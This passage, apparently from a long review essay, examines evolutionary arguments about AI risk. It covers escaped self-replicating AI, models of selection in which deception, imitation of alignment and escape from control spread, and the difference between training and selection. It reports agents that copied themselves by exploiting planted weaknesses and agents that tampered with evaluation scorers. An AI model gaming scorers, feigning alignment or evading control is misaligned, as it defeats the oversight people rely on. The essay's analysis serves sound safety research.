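Boudry thinks AI systems will probably start reproducing in the wild at some point, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He also accepts Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning that attempts to remove such systems would favour the ones hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Suppose each escaped program makes an average of 1.5 copies of itself and then stops running, unless defenders catch it first. Defenders catch 40% of the programs before they reproduce, which lowers the average to 0.9 copies. They catch only 20% of a rare variant that is harder to detect, so each program of that variant leaves an average of 1.2 copies. If there are 10,000 ordinary programs and ten of the variant at the start, the total falls to about 1,600 after 20 generations, and defenders might think they are winning. After 30 generations,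 the total is back up to about 2,800, and 85% of the programs are the variant.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that control will select for ways around it unless it is 100% effective. Defenders can still win with imperfect control, but they have to keep every variant, including any that appear while they are working, below an average of one new copy per existing copy. In the example, catching just over a third of the evasive variant's copies would make it die out too.

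Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that viruses often become less lethal. But the myxoma virus still killed most of the rabbits it infected after it evolved to be milder. Computer viruses are a better comparison, but most of them don't vary on their own, and they can't study the defences against them. An AI system that could do both might be harder to defend against.

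### How close is unsupervised reproduction?

Both sides of the PNAS exchange want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how urgent the danger is. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit instructions and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They admit that these abilities did not evolve, but warn that such abilities could make an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry thinks that current AI has been completely domesticated throughout its history and is not close to escaping domestication.

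The tests that Müller and colleagues cite show less than the paper's wording suggests. Their evidence for unauthorised copying is Palisade's experiment, in which researchers told the models to copy themselves and planted the weaknesses that the models exploited. To evolve, an escaped lineage would also have to survive for several generations, vary, and pass on the variations that help it spread. None of the tests shows a lineage doing this outside a laboratory.

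Boudry's timescale is also open to doubt. In one essay he says that a desire for dominance would require thousands of generations of blind selection unless someone programmed it, and in another he speaks of millions of rounds. Evolving a complex drive from nothing might well take that long, but a trait that already exists can spread much faster. In the earlier example of flexible behaviour, a 5% advantage took a trait from one in a thousand individuals to half the population in about 140 generations. If some systems already imitate human self-preservation, selection only needs to spread that behaviour.

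There is a similar disagreement about laboratory systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that determine which of its agents reproduce. He is right about who does the selecting, and this system remains firmly in the breeder setting. But it does show that agents can produce useful heritable variation, which an escaped lineage would need.

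Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. For example, some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because it might cause blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He accepts that a risk of catastrophe could justify special caution. Since he also supports a ban on self-replicating agents, the principle matters mainly for more expensive measures, such as restrictions on AI that people supervise.

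Rana and Singh try to make the boundary between the two settings measurable. They propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of changes to prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Developers could release a system only if it could not rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, it passed shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations, and developers could revoke each variant.

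These rules would give regulators something definite to check, and could reveal, before anyone lost control, that a company's agents had begun to form lineages. They would work much less well for models that people can download, because someone who runs a copy on a private computer can ignore a revocation and keep no records. Rana and Singh's thresholds would therefore help most in the breeder setting, by showing companies when they are about to leave it.

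### What counts as a goal?

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew how soon AI could reproduce without supervision. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people use the word "goal" both for the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which belong to a coherent self and include a deep impulse to survive, and for the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems, which involve no self. He thinks people who predict AI takeover usually slip from the second meaning to the first.

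Boudry makes a similar point about deception. A moth with markings that fool predators doesn't know it is deceiving them, but its genes have an "interest" in the deception because it affects how many copies of those genes survive. He says that a language model has no such interest once people are using it. It may produce deceptive text because it learned from text that people wrote, and it may declare its love in a romantic story for the same reason.

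The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. He also points out that many AI products combine dozens of models, each of which starts up for a brief task and then stops, so there is no single lasting entity to preserve itself.

Drexler's point is a strong objection to treating a model in training like an animal struggling to survive. It is weaker after training, when companies and users choose which whole systems to keep, modify or drop. Selection can also act on parts through the wholes they produce, as it does when genes spread or disappear because of how organisms fare. Selection would favor self-protection or resource acquisition by a running system if that behavior led to more copies of the system's parameters. A product made of many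 short-lived models could still belong to a lineage if people kept copying its code and instructions.

Boudry's denial that models have an interest in deception also conflicts with his account of domestication. If people breed AI systems for helpfulness, systems that seem helpful leave more successors. A model that flatters its users into believing false things could leave more successors for the same reason. This is the same kind of feedback loop that gives the moth's genes an interest, even though the individual model gains nothing. Boudry can reply that developers notice deception and remove it, but that reply is about how well developers catch deception, not whether models can have interests.

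Boudry's two kinds of goal also leave out an intermediate case, a system that represents an outcome and works towards it in varied circumstances without any sense of self or desire to survive. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face coordinated for days to trick an evaluation's scorer. Animals' drives also depend more on context than his description suggests, since fear of a lion can override hunger.

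The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, defends ordinary talk of AI goals because it helps predict what systems do. The group was replying to Séb Krier of Google, who objects to the assumption that advanced AI must come as a single entity with its own drives. Boudry sides with Krier. A description that predicts behaviour in one setting may still fail in another. Saying that a model "wants" to finish its task may correctly predict that it will look for a way around an obstacle, but it doesn't follow that the model will resist deletion when it has no task, or that it cares how many copies of itself exist.

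## What the mathematical models show

Hendrycks made his 2023 case almost entirely in words rather than mathematics. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of mathematical models, so he wanted to see one before accepting Hendrycks's estimate that the probability of doom was above 80%.

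Cowen asked for a model that included both selection by users and contracts. People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AI should evolve to please people, at least for a while. Economists who study contracts look at how an employer who can't watch a worker closely can still get good work by tying pay to results, and Cowen thought people could treat AI systems the same way. People might stop investing in systems that did no work.

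Researchers have since built several models. Harris describes AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones to run, and Lo and Zhao describe human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. In both models, people's choices influence which systems get copied, but neither model includes contracts.

### Fisher's theorem and how mutation breaks it

Harris starts from the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If copies are perfect, average fitness changes in each generation by

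Var(w)/w̄

which is the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. This is the Price equation with fitness itself as the trait and a transmission term of zero. In the earlier example of 100 programs, average fitness was 2 and the variance was 1, so the theorem predicts a rise of 0.5. Three quarters of the next generation carry the better trait, and its average fitness is indeed 2.5. Since a variance can't be negative, average fitness never falls.

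With mutation, average fitness can stay level or fall despite selection. When a third of the carriers' copies lost the trait, average fitness stayed at 2. If half had lost it, average fitness would have dropped to 1.75.

Mutation can even make a fitter variant lose, an effect called survival of the flattest. Imagine a landscape in which each place is a possible design and its height is that design's fitness. Mutation moves each copy a random distance from its parent. On a bell-shaped hill of height f and width s, with mutations of typical size σ, a settled population multiplies in each generation by

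λ = f × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s²

Here d is the number of dimensions, or independent ways a design can vary. The fraction in brackets is the penalty for mutation, which becomes more severe as mutations get larger relative to the hill.

Suppose a two-dimensional landscape has a sharp peak of height 2 and a plateau of height 1. If mutations are as large as the peak is wide, ν is 1 and λ is 2 × 0.38 ≈ 0.76. If the plateau is ten times as wide as the mutations are large, ν is 0.01 and λ is about 0.90. The best designs on the peak leave twice as many copies as the best on the plateau, but so many of those copies fall off the peak that the plateau's population grows by about 18% per generation relative to the peak's. Starting from one individual in a thousand, the plateau's population would make up half the total after about 41 generations. In one dimension, copies have fewer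 directions in which to fall, so the peak would win, with a λ of 1.24 against the plateau's 0.95. Harris notes that experiments on virus evolution have confirmed the effect.

### A tree of designs

The formula assumes mutations are random and roughly reversible. An AI system that designs its successor might change almost everything at once, and not at random. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. A lineage never returns to an earlier program, and it is unlikely to run out of new ones, since the number of possible programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

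In the model, people decide how much computation to give each program's descendants, but they can't choose which successors a program proposes. A program's fitness is the amount of computation its descendants are given.

Average fitness does not have to rise on such a tree. If each program designs exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself, there are no alternatives to select between, so fitness can fall forever, even towards zero. Harris admits this seems an odd way for an intelligent system to behave. But a temporary fall could also be a step towards later success, so a program's own fitness is a poor predictor of its lineage's later success.

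Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent. If Z(t) is the size of a program's lineage after t generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the value that Z(t)^(1/t) approaches as t grows. This is the lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation. For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 0.5 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's lineage has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 0.5 × 2⁹ = 256. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B is more successful in the long run even though A has the higher initial fitness.

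A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. If all the exponents exist, evolution becomes a process of elimination. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1 and its two possible successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Each later program also has one better and one worse successor, but the change in fitness halves each time. Descendants of the 1.5 program can approach a fitness of 2, while descendants of the 0.5 program can never exceed 1. Any decrease permanently lowers the limit for later descendants, and in the long run only programs with no decrease in their ancestry keep a share of the population.

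### What locking adds

To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more locked copies. If the fitness of reachable programs also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, f*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

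The proof compares two growth rates. Let f* be 2 and η be 10%, and call a program "good" if its fitness is above 1.9. Some good program must be reachable, since otherwise the limit would be lower. Its locked copies multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. Everything else multiplies by at most 1.9, because programs that aren't good have a fitness of 1.9 or less, and good programs that aren't locked put a tenth of their copies into the locked group, which leaves at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. So the good locked programs take over. The same reasoning works for any threshold just below 2.

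Under a weaker condition, where each program has only a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can keep oscillating because later descendants may still be worse.

Locking looks fairly realistic in one respect, since developers can store an old model and run it again. But the theorem also relies on Harris's assumption that a program's fitness never changes, whatever its rivals do and however people's needs develop. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the best reachable design might take over only after an enormous number of generations.

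The result fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can be so successful that its offspring outnumber all earlier locked copies, even if most of those offspring don't work. With η at 10%, nearly 90% of the population could repeatedly have a fitness of zero while average fitness reached new highs.

### Usefulness, catastrophe and deception

A program has high fitness when people give it many resources, whether or not it is good for them. Harris writes μ(f) for the average usefulness of programs with fitness f. If locking holds, fitness has an upper limit f*, and μ is continuous and bounded, then expected usefulness converges to μ(f*). This is reassuring only if the programs with the highest fitness are useful on average, because the population converges just as reliably if they are harmful on average.

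Harris's theorem also doesn't cover unlimited harm. In his example, usefulness equals log f, so a program with zero fitness is infinitely bad. However rare such programs become, a single one keeps expected usefulness at minus infinity. The theorem also describes only the distant future, so finite harms can still outweigh a great deal of good before the population converges. If 999,999 programs each provide one unit of benefit and one program does a billion units of harm, the average is about −999.

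Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the system. Programs inherit the two parts independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 1, total fitness approaches 11, which requires both parts to approach their maximum. Deception therefore rises to its limit even though it contributes little to fitness, and this can happen without any program intending to deceive.

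This result depends on capability and deception not interfering with each other. Suppose the most deceptive designs gained 1 from deception, but it left them so little computation for real work that capability contributed 8 instead of 10. Their total would be 9, lower than an honest design's 10. People could also detect deception and reduce the resources of deceptive systems, which would make deception's contribution negative.

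### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of on human judgement. Systems would then gain nothing from deceiving human evaluators. He accepts that they could still find ways to score well without doing what people want.

Objective tests are proxies too. GenProg's empty list, Ofria's organisms and the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its scorer's markers all got past automatic tests. Harris's remedy removes the reward for directly fooling people, but an agent that tampers with an automatic scorer still misleads everyone who reads the score. The remedy seems most promising where passing the test is almost the same as achieving the goal, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof. It helps much less with honesty or good advice, because people don't know how to define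 these as computational tasks.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate several variants of themselves in each generation and keep the one that an evaluator rates best. If the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can correct the error, but this may be slow.

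A simulation also suggests that the quality of the test matters more than how strictly people apply it. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gave each simulated model a set of "beliefs". Every belief had a score on an alignment test and a separate real value, and models with higher scores were more likely to reproduce. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. The share of deceptive beliefs in the final population was about 35% when scores and values were unrelated and zero when they were perfectly correlated. Selecting more strictly on the test made the population settle faster but hardly changed the result.

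In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, 32% of the final ones were deceptive. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because some beliefs from the neutral group also score well and do harm. In a further version with mutation, deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined improving evaluators with tests that changed over time.

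### Helping people as insurance

In Harris's model, people decide how much computation every program gets. Lo and Zhao model what happens when AI lineages can also grow by their own means. The individuals in their model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. They classify instances by behavior rather than by goals. An instance is "aligned" if it spends part of its resources on a service to people, and "self-directed" if it spends everything on replication.

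Because the instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, they can all fail at once, and this changes which behaviour grows fastest. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this with a simple example. In 80% of generations the environment rewards instances that complete their task, and in the other 20% it rewards those that follow a rule of conduct. Instances that made the other choice leave no copies. A single instance has the best chance of success, 80%, if it always chooses the task. But a lineage whose instances all do this dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of instances choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although each instance then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

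In the model of humans and AI, the rare bad generation is one with a shared failure, such as a flaw in a lineage's weights or a loss of power. This happens with probability p. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m copies and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c), where c is the fraction of its resources it spends helping people. After a failure, people prefer to restore instances that helped them, so they restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, where s measures how accurately they target their help. A restored instance leaves H copies. Every instance, restored or not, also leaves A copies through the lineage's own means of recovery.

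If a share x of the lineage is aligned, its average logarithmic growth per generation is

G(x) = p log[A + H(1 − s + (2s − 1)x)] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cx)]

The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A larger x increases growth after failures and reduces it in normal times. If s is above one half, setting the derivative to zero gives the share that grows fastest:

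x* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + A/H)/(2s − 1)

If this is negative, the best share is zero, and if it is above one, the best share is one.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 20 generations, helping takes 10% of an instance's resources, and people target perfectly. Let m be 2 and H be 1, with no independent recovery. The formula gives x* = 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Over 19 normal generations and one failure, a fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the failure wipes it out. A fully aligned lineage grows by a factor of 1.8¹⁹, and a half-aligned one by 1.9¹⁹ × 0.5, which is about 40% more. By helping people, the lineage gives up some growth in normal generations to avoid being wiped out, even if no instance understands this or cares about people.

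With the same values of p and c, the aligned share that selection favours is:

| Targeting accuracy (s) | No independent recovery | Independent recovery 20% of human help | Independent recovery 60% of human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For any alignment to survive, targeting accuracy must exceed

[(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p]/[(1 − p)c + 2p]

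which is about 74% here for a lineage that can't recover on its own. The ratio A/H must also be below

(2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

which is about 0.53 with perfect targeting. A lineage that can restore itself even half as well as people can has almost no reason to help them.

Dependence on people is therefore not enough for selection to favour alignment. If people restore helpful and unhelpful instances equally often, the helpful ones have no selective advantage, however much they benefit society. A richer society may support more AI systems, but lineages that contributed nothing gain as much as those that helped.

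The mixture also requires instances of the same lineage to act independently, but copies of one model may well behave alike in the same situation. If they all act together in each generation, mixing can't protect the lineage, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example with perfect targeting, full alignment then survives only if independent recovery is below about 16% of human help, whereas partial alignment survives up to 53% when instances act independently.

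Ordinary rewards can have a larger effect than rescue after failures. If people also reward instances in normal generations, selection favours full alignment when (2s − 1)B ≥ c, where B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal yield. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1 in place of relatedness. At 80% accuracy, a reward worth a sixth of normal yield is enough to offset helping that takes 10% of an instance's resources. Cowen's expectation that AI would evolve to please people corresponds to this case. But this result depends on people rewarding systems that really help them, and a system that only pleases people could collect the same reward.

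### How the incentive can disappear

Selection can weaken a lineage's dependence on people. In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages can put resources into their own recovery instead of helping people. With 95% targeting accuracy, H equal to 1 and helping that takes 10% of an instance's resources, each unit of resources used to help people yields 0.9/0.1 = 9 units of recovery. If a unit put into backup systems yields 8, the lineage keeps helping people, but if it yields 10, selection replaces all the help with backup systems. A growing AI population can have a similar effect without better technology. If people can restore only a limited number of instances, each instance gets less help from them as the population grows, and A/H rises.

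People may also stop targeting, because finding out which systems really help takes time and money, while everyone benefits if AI becomes more helpful. Targeting is therefore a public good, and people who leave the checking to others do better than those who do it. In the first column of the table, if some people target perfectly and the rest help at random, at least 49% must target before selection favours any alignment. Selection eliminates the people who target, however common they are at first, if they receive none of the benefit privately. If they keep enough of it, targeting can sustain itself once enough people take part.

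This result relies on the odd assumption that people inherit their approach to targeting and that each approach becomes more or less common through births. In reality, a government could tax everyone to pay for evaluators, or a company could change its policy overnight. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human responses may depend on institutions and collective decisions. The public-good problem is a good reason to create such institutions, but a model in which approaches spread only through births is weak evidence that people will fail to create them.

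### Some alignment may be too little

Selection can maintain some helpful behaviour without maintaining enough for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it. AI has more influence on human growth as it becomes more abundant relative to people. If this influence has no upper limit, the required aligned share is

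harm per unit of self-directed activity ÷ (harm + benefit per unit of aligned activity)

If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, one third of AI activity must be aligned to sustain the human population. In the table, a lineage with some independent recovery and perfect human targeting settles at 31% aligned activity, slightly below that threshold. The human population would eventually decline to zero, provided that AI could keep growing faster than people without their help.

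AI that can't recover without people is less dangerous in this respect. As the human population falls, failures destroy more and more of the AI population, and the AI's harmful influence shrinks. People can then recover, so the two populations may rise and fall repeatedly. If AI can recover without people, the result can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different sequences of failures. In 52% of them, alignment reached the level needed for human survival within ten human generations.

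Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from wide ranges, assuming no independent recovery and no rewards in normal times. The aligned share was high enough in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal yield raised this to 36.4%, so the pessimistic results depend heavily on leaving out rewards like those Cowen had in mind. These percentages are not probabilities of human survival, because Lo and Zhao had no data for choosing realistic ranges.

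### Why harsher penalties can backfire

Lo and Zhao also model a period in which people can restrict the copying of systems that they judge to be self-directed. Besides complying or accepting the penalty, a lineage can imitate alignment or copy itself outside the channels that people control. Suppose that evaluators misjudge 10% of systems, that real help takes 10% of a system's resources, and that imitation takes 15% and escape 20%. Growth relative to an unrestricted self-directed system is then:

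| Reduction in copying | Self-directed | Compliant | Imitating alignment | Escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A 10% penalty is too weak to make compliance worthwhile. At 90%, imitation does best, because evaluators mistakenly punish some compliant systems and the penalty is severe. More accurate evaluation widens the range in which compliance does best, but if imitation took fewer resources than real help, no penalty would favour compliance.

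Like Harris's result on deception, this one shows that misleading behaviour can spread without a plan to mislead. In this model, imperfect control can still favour compliance, as long as penalties are neither too weak nor too strong. This is a reason for caution about Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's argument that imperfect control selects for ways to evade it.

### What the models assume

The two models differ in how much control people have over fitness. In Harris's model, people set the fitness of every program, so it belongs to the breeder setting. He treats them as a single decision-maker, although Cowen had asked for a model of decentralised choices. In Lo and Zhao's model, people influence fitness through help, rewards and penalties, but fitness also depends on a lineage's own recovery, so the model can also describe what happens after people lose control of copying.

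Harris's programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do. Lo and Zhao's lineages affect each other only indirectly, by using up limited human help or changing the size of the human population. Neither model allows one AI system to seize another's computers or money, the kind of competition that would most directly favour systems that take resources aggressively.

The models also make nearly opposite assumptions about inheritance. Except for locked copies, successors in Harris's model can differ from their parents in almost every way. In Lo and Zhao's model, descendants inherit exactly their lineage's probability of helping people. Neither model includes merging or borrowing between lineages, although AI developers routinely borrow from each other.

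Neither model contains a represented goal. Harris considers it unhelpful to attribute intentions to the programs in his model, and Lo and Zhao define alignment by behaviour, not by internal objectives. A self-directed instance could be an agent that wants more computers, or an ordinary program whose owner spends all of the program's earnings on running more copies. The results describe what share of a population each kind of system makes up.

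Both models start from premise 1, that heritable differences in copying produce selection. Harris adds the qualification that selection can operate while average fitness falls. The results on deception and imitation clearly support premise 2, that selection spreads whatever causes copying.

Neither model tests premise 3, that pursuing survival, copying and resources as goals is an especially good way to get copied. Lo and Zhao assume that helping people takes resources away from replication, which gives self-directed systems an advantage in normal times. They show that shared failures and well-targeted human support can outweigh this advantage. This weakens the claim that selection always favours systems that spend everything on their own spread. But the model doesn't show whether a system with the goal of spreading would outperform one that behaves the same way without that goal.

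On premise 4, both models assume that AI systems undergo selection, and neither measures how strong selection is compared with design. Harris's examples without locking show how AI designers' choices could prevent fitness from rising. Lo and Zhao assume each lineage contains infinitely many instances, so the luck of individual instances averages out. They also usually assume that AI behaviour adapts immediately to whatever grows fastest.

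In simulations of three cases, the adjustment after human control ended typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. It can be faster where people help indiscriminately. If alignment takes 5% of a system's resources and failures are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls by about 92% in 50 generations, or 25 years. Even at that rate, developers, or AI systems that design their successors, would have dozens of chances to change what the next generation inherits.

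## Selection among systems and change within one mind

Harris's model and Lo and Zhao's model describe what share of a population each kind of AI system makes up. Selection may not explain what a particular system is trying to do, because it makes some systems more common than others without changing any of them. If a system seeks resources, it does so because of how its developers trained it, and it would do the same if it had no rivals.

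The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the point in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a room that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any one child does. Each child learned to read at home or at school, before anyone applied the rule.

This objection limits what the evolutionary argument explains, but not necessarily what it predicts. Someone who meets a child from the room can safely expect the child to read well. Similarly, if 1% of the models that companies train are resource-seekers, and companies release these three times as often as other models, about 3% of released models will be resource-seekers. A user can then take 3% as the chance that a given released model is one. Sober's point doesn't refute the evolutionary argument's conclusion that such agents will predominate, because that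 conclusion is about proportions. But it does mean nobody can assume that training gives a network a drive to survive just because evolution gave animals one.

### Can selection explain an individual's traits?

The philosopher Karen Neander replied to Sober, in papers from 1988 onwards, that selection also affects which variants can arise. Complex traits evolve in stages, and if selection makes an early stage common, the next stage can arise in more individuals. For example, suppose a mutation occurs in one birth in a million and is useful only to individuals that already have trait A. If ten individuals in each generation are born with A, the mutation will turn up in one of them about once in 100,000 generations. If selection spreads A to a million individuals in each generation, it will turn up in one of them about once per generation. Avida's digital organisms fit this account, since EQU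 evolved only in runs that also rewarded simpler operations.

Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, explains that people on Sober's side can agree that selection explains why an adaptation arises in a population, and deny only that it explains why a particular individual has it. They argue that if selection explained why an organism has trait G rather than trait B, the organism would have had B if selection had favoured B. But in that case its parent, which had G, would have left either no offspring or offspring with G, so the organism would have had G or never existed. This argument assumes that an organism couldn't have had a different parent.

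Birch rejects the test because it fails whenever two causes would each have been enough. Leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris might both stop a traveller from reaching Paris. He would still have been stuck if only one of them had happened, so by this test neither explains why he didn't arrive. Birch's similar example is a dark moth whose parents carried the gene variant for dark colouring. If selection against pale moths is so strong that pale parents would have died before reproducing, it's false that the moth would have been pale if its parents had been. The test therefore implies that the parents' genes don't help explain the moth's colour, which is absurd.

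He prefers the philosopher Michael Strevens's method, which is to describe the most plausible way the other outcome could have happened and then identify what would have had to be different. For this moth to be pale, its parents would have needed different genes and pale moths would have needed a better chance of surviving. The parents' genes and pale moths' chance of surviving therefore both help explain its colour.

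I find Birch's criticism of the test convincing, but it helps the evolutionary argument only where one AI system inherits its traits from another. It doesn't apply to a network that starts from random weights and acquires all its traits in training.

### How training changes one network

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the billions. Gradient descent measures the network's error, called the loss, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, if a network has a single weight x and a loss of (x − 3)², the slope of the loss at x = 0 is −6. Moving x downhill by a tenth of the slope changes it to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step takes x to 1.08, and further steps bring it close to 3.

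Evolution would instead act on a population with many values of x. Individuals with values nearer 3 would leave more copies, so the average would approach 3 even if no individual's value ever changed.

The two processes can still have much the same result. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that trains one network by trial and error:

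1. Add a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight.
2. Calculate the new loss.
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the change.
4. If it has risen by an amount ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old weights. A larger β makes the procedure stricter.

If the mutations are small enough, the average of many runs provably follows gradient descent, where each step moves a weight by the slope times a learning rate of βσ²/2.

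An example with one weight shows why. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in the weight, with σ = 0.1 and β = 1. Half of the mutations lower the weight, and the procedure keeps all of them, contributing an average of −0.0399 per attempt. The other half raise it, but the procedure rejects some of these, so they contribute only +0.0313. The net movement is about −0.0086. Gradient descent with the matching learning rate of 0.005 would move the weight by −0.0100 (0.005 × 2), so the match is only rough for mutations of this size. With mutations a tenth as large, the two would differ by less than 2%. Even then, the match holds only on average. When σ is 0.1, one mutation typically changes the weight by about 0.1, more than ten times the average movement, so the weight fluctuates considerably in a single run.

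Whitelam and colleagues also tested the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve, including one with 90 weights and one with 7,489. With the strictest rule, which never accepts a rise in the loss, the average over many runs closely matched a form of gradient descent that keeps its steps the same size however steep the slope is. With a less strict rule, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still resembled it. The average no longer matches gradient descent if mutations are too large, and the proof doesn't cover methods in which networks exchange information or change their structure.

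The result doesn't make training a case of selection in Lewontin's sense, because the procedure has only one network at a time and, as Whitelam and colleagues point out, doesn't need a population. It does suggest that random mutation and calculated steps differ less than they seem to, and that what each process keeps matters more. The procedure keeps changes that lower the loss, so a tendency to seek resources would become established in the network only if it reduced errors on the training task, whereas in nature it would spread if it led to more offspring.

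In connectionist models of learning, simple units produce complex behaviour because learning adjusts the connections between them. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) argue more broadly that selection works in an equivalent way when it alters how genes interact in a developing body or how species interact in an ecosystem. They hope this equivalence will help explain whether evolution can prepare organisms for environments their ancestors never met, much as a trained network can handle examples it hasn't seen.

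Evolution and learning also share some simpler mathematics. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted the evidence, then divides by the average across hypotheses. Selection multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness, then divides by average fitness. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and one predicted the evidence three times as strongly as the other, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75, as the trait's share did in the example of the 100 programs. But hypotheses have no drive to survive, so a shared equation is weak evidence that two processes produce the same motives.

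### Do parts of a network compete?

Selection may happen inside the network. Christiano's "greedy" patterns, which expand their own influence during training, would be an example. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the idea to motives, counting a motive as fit if the behaviour it leads to does well in training.

Gradient descent doesn't copy parts of a network, so the best candidate for the role of copying is growing influence over what the network does. If one method of solving a problem determines 2% of the network's answers before an update and 3% afterwards, it has become more common in roughly the way a gene does. Heredity is strong because each update changes the weights only slightly. But the method has grown without reproducing, so it has no offspring that could vary independently.

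The speed of change can also differ. Suppose a network uses strategy A with probability p and strategy B otherwise, and A earns more reward by an amount Δ. If A and B were types in a population and Δ were the difference in their growth rates, A's share would rise at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ. Now suppose that a single weight determines p by way of the usual S-shaped curve. A small change in the weight alters p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), and this factor enters twice, once in the slope that gradient descent follows and once in the effect of each step. The rate is then proportional to

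p²(1 − p)²Δ

Under selection, a strategy with a 1% share spreads at about 4% of the speed it would have with a 50% share. Under this form of gradient descent, the figure is 0.16%. It may therefore be much harder for training to amplify a rare motive than for selection to amplify a rare mutation. However, some training methods correct for the difference, and real networks have many weights that affect several strategies at once.

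Rivalry also benefits parts of a network less than it benefits organisms. Gradient descent adjusts all the parts to reduce the same loss, so if one part blocked another that gave better answers, later updates would tend to weaken the obstruction. This supports Drexler's point that training doesn't put whole systems under pressure to survive. It doesn't settle what happens when two motives lead to equally good answers, because the loss is then the same for both.

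### Learned optimisers

Training might produce a goal-directed agent even without competition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described how training could produce a learned optimiser, a system that itself searches for actions that serve an internal objective. Developers choose the training objective, but the system's own objective can be different, as long as pursuing it led to good results in training.

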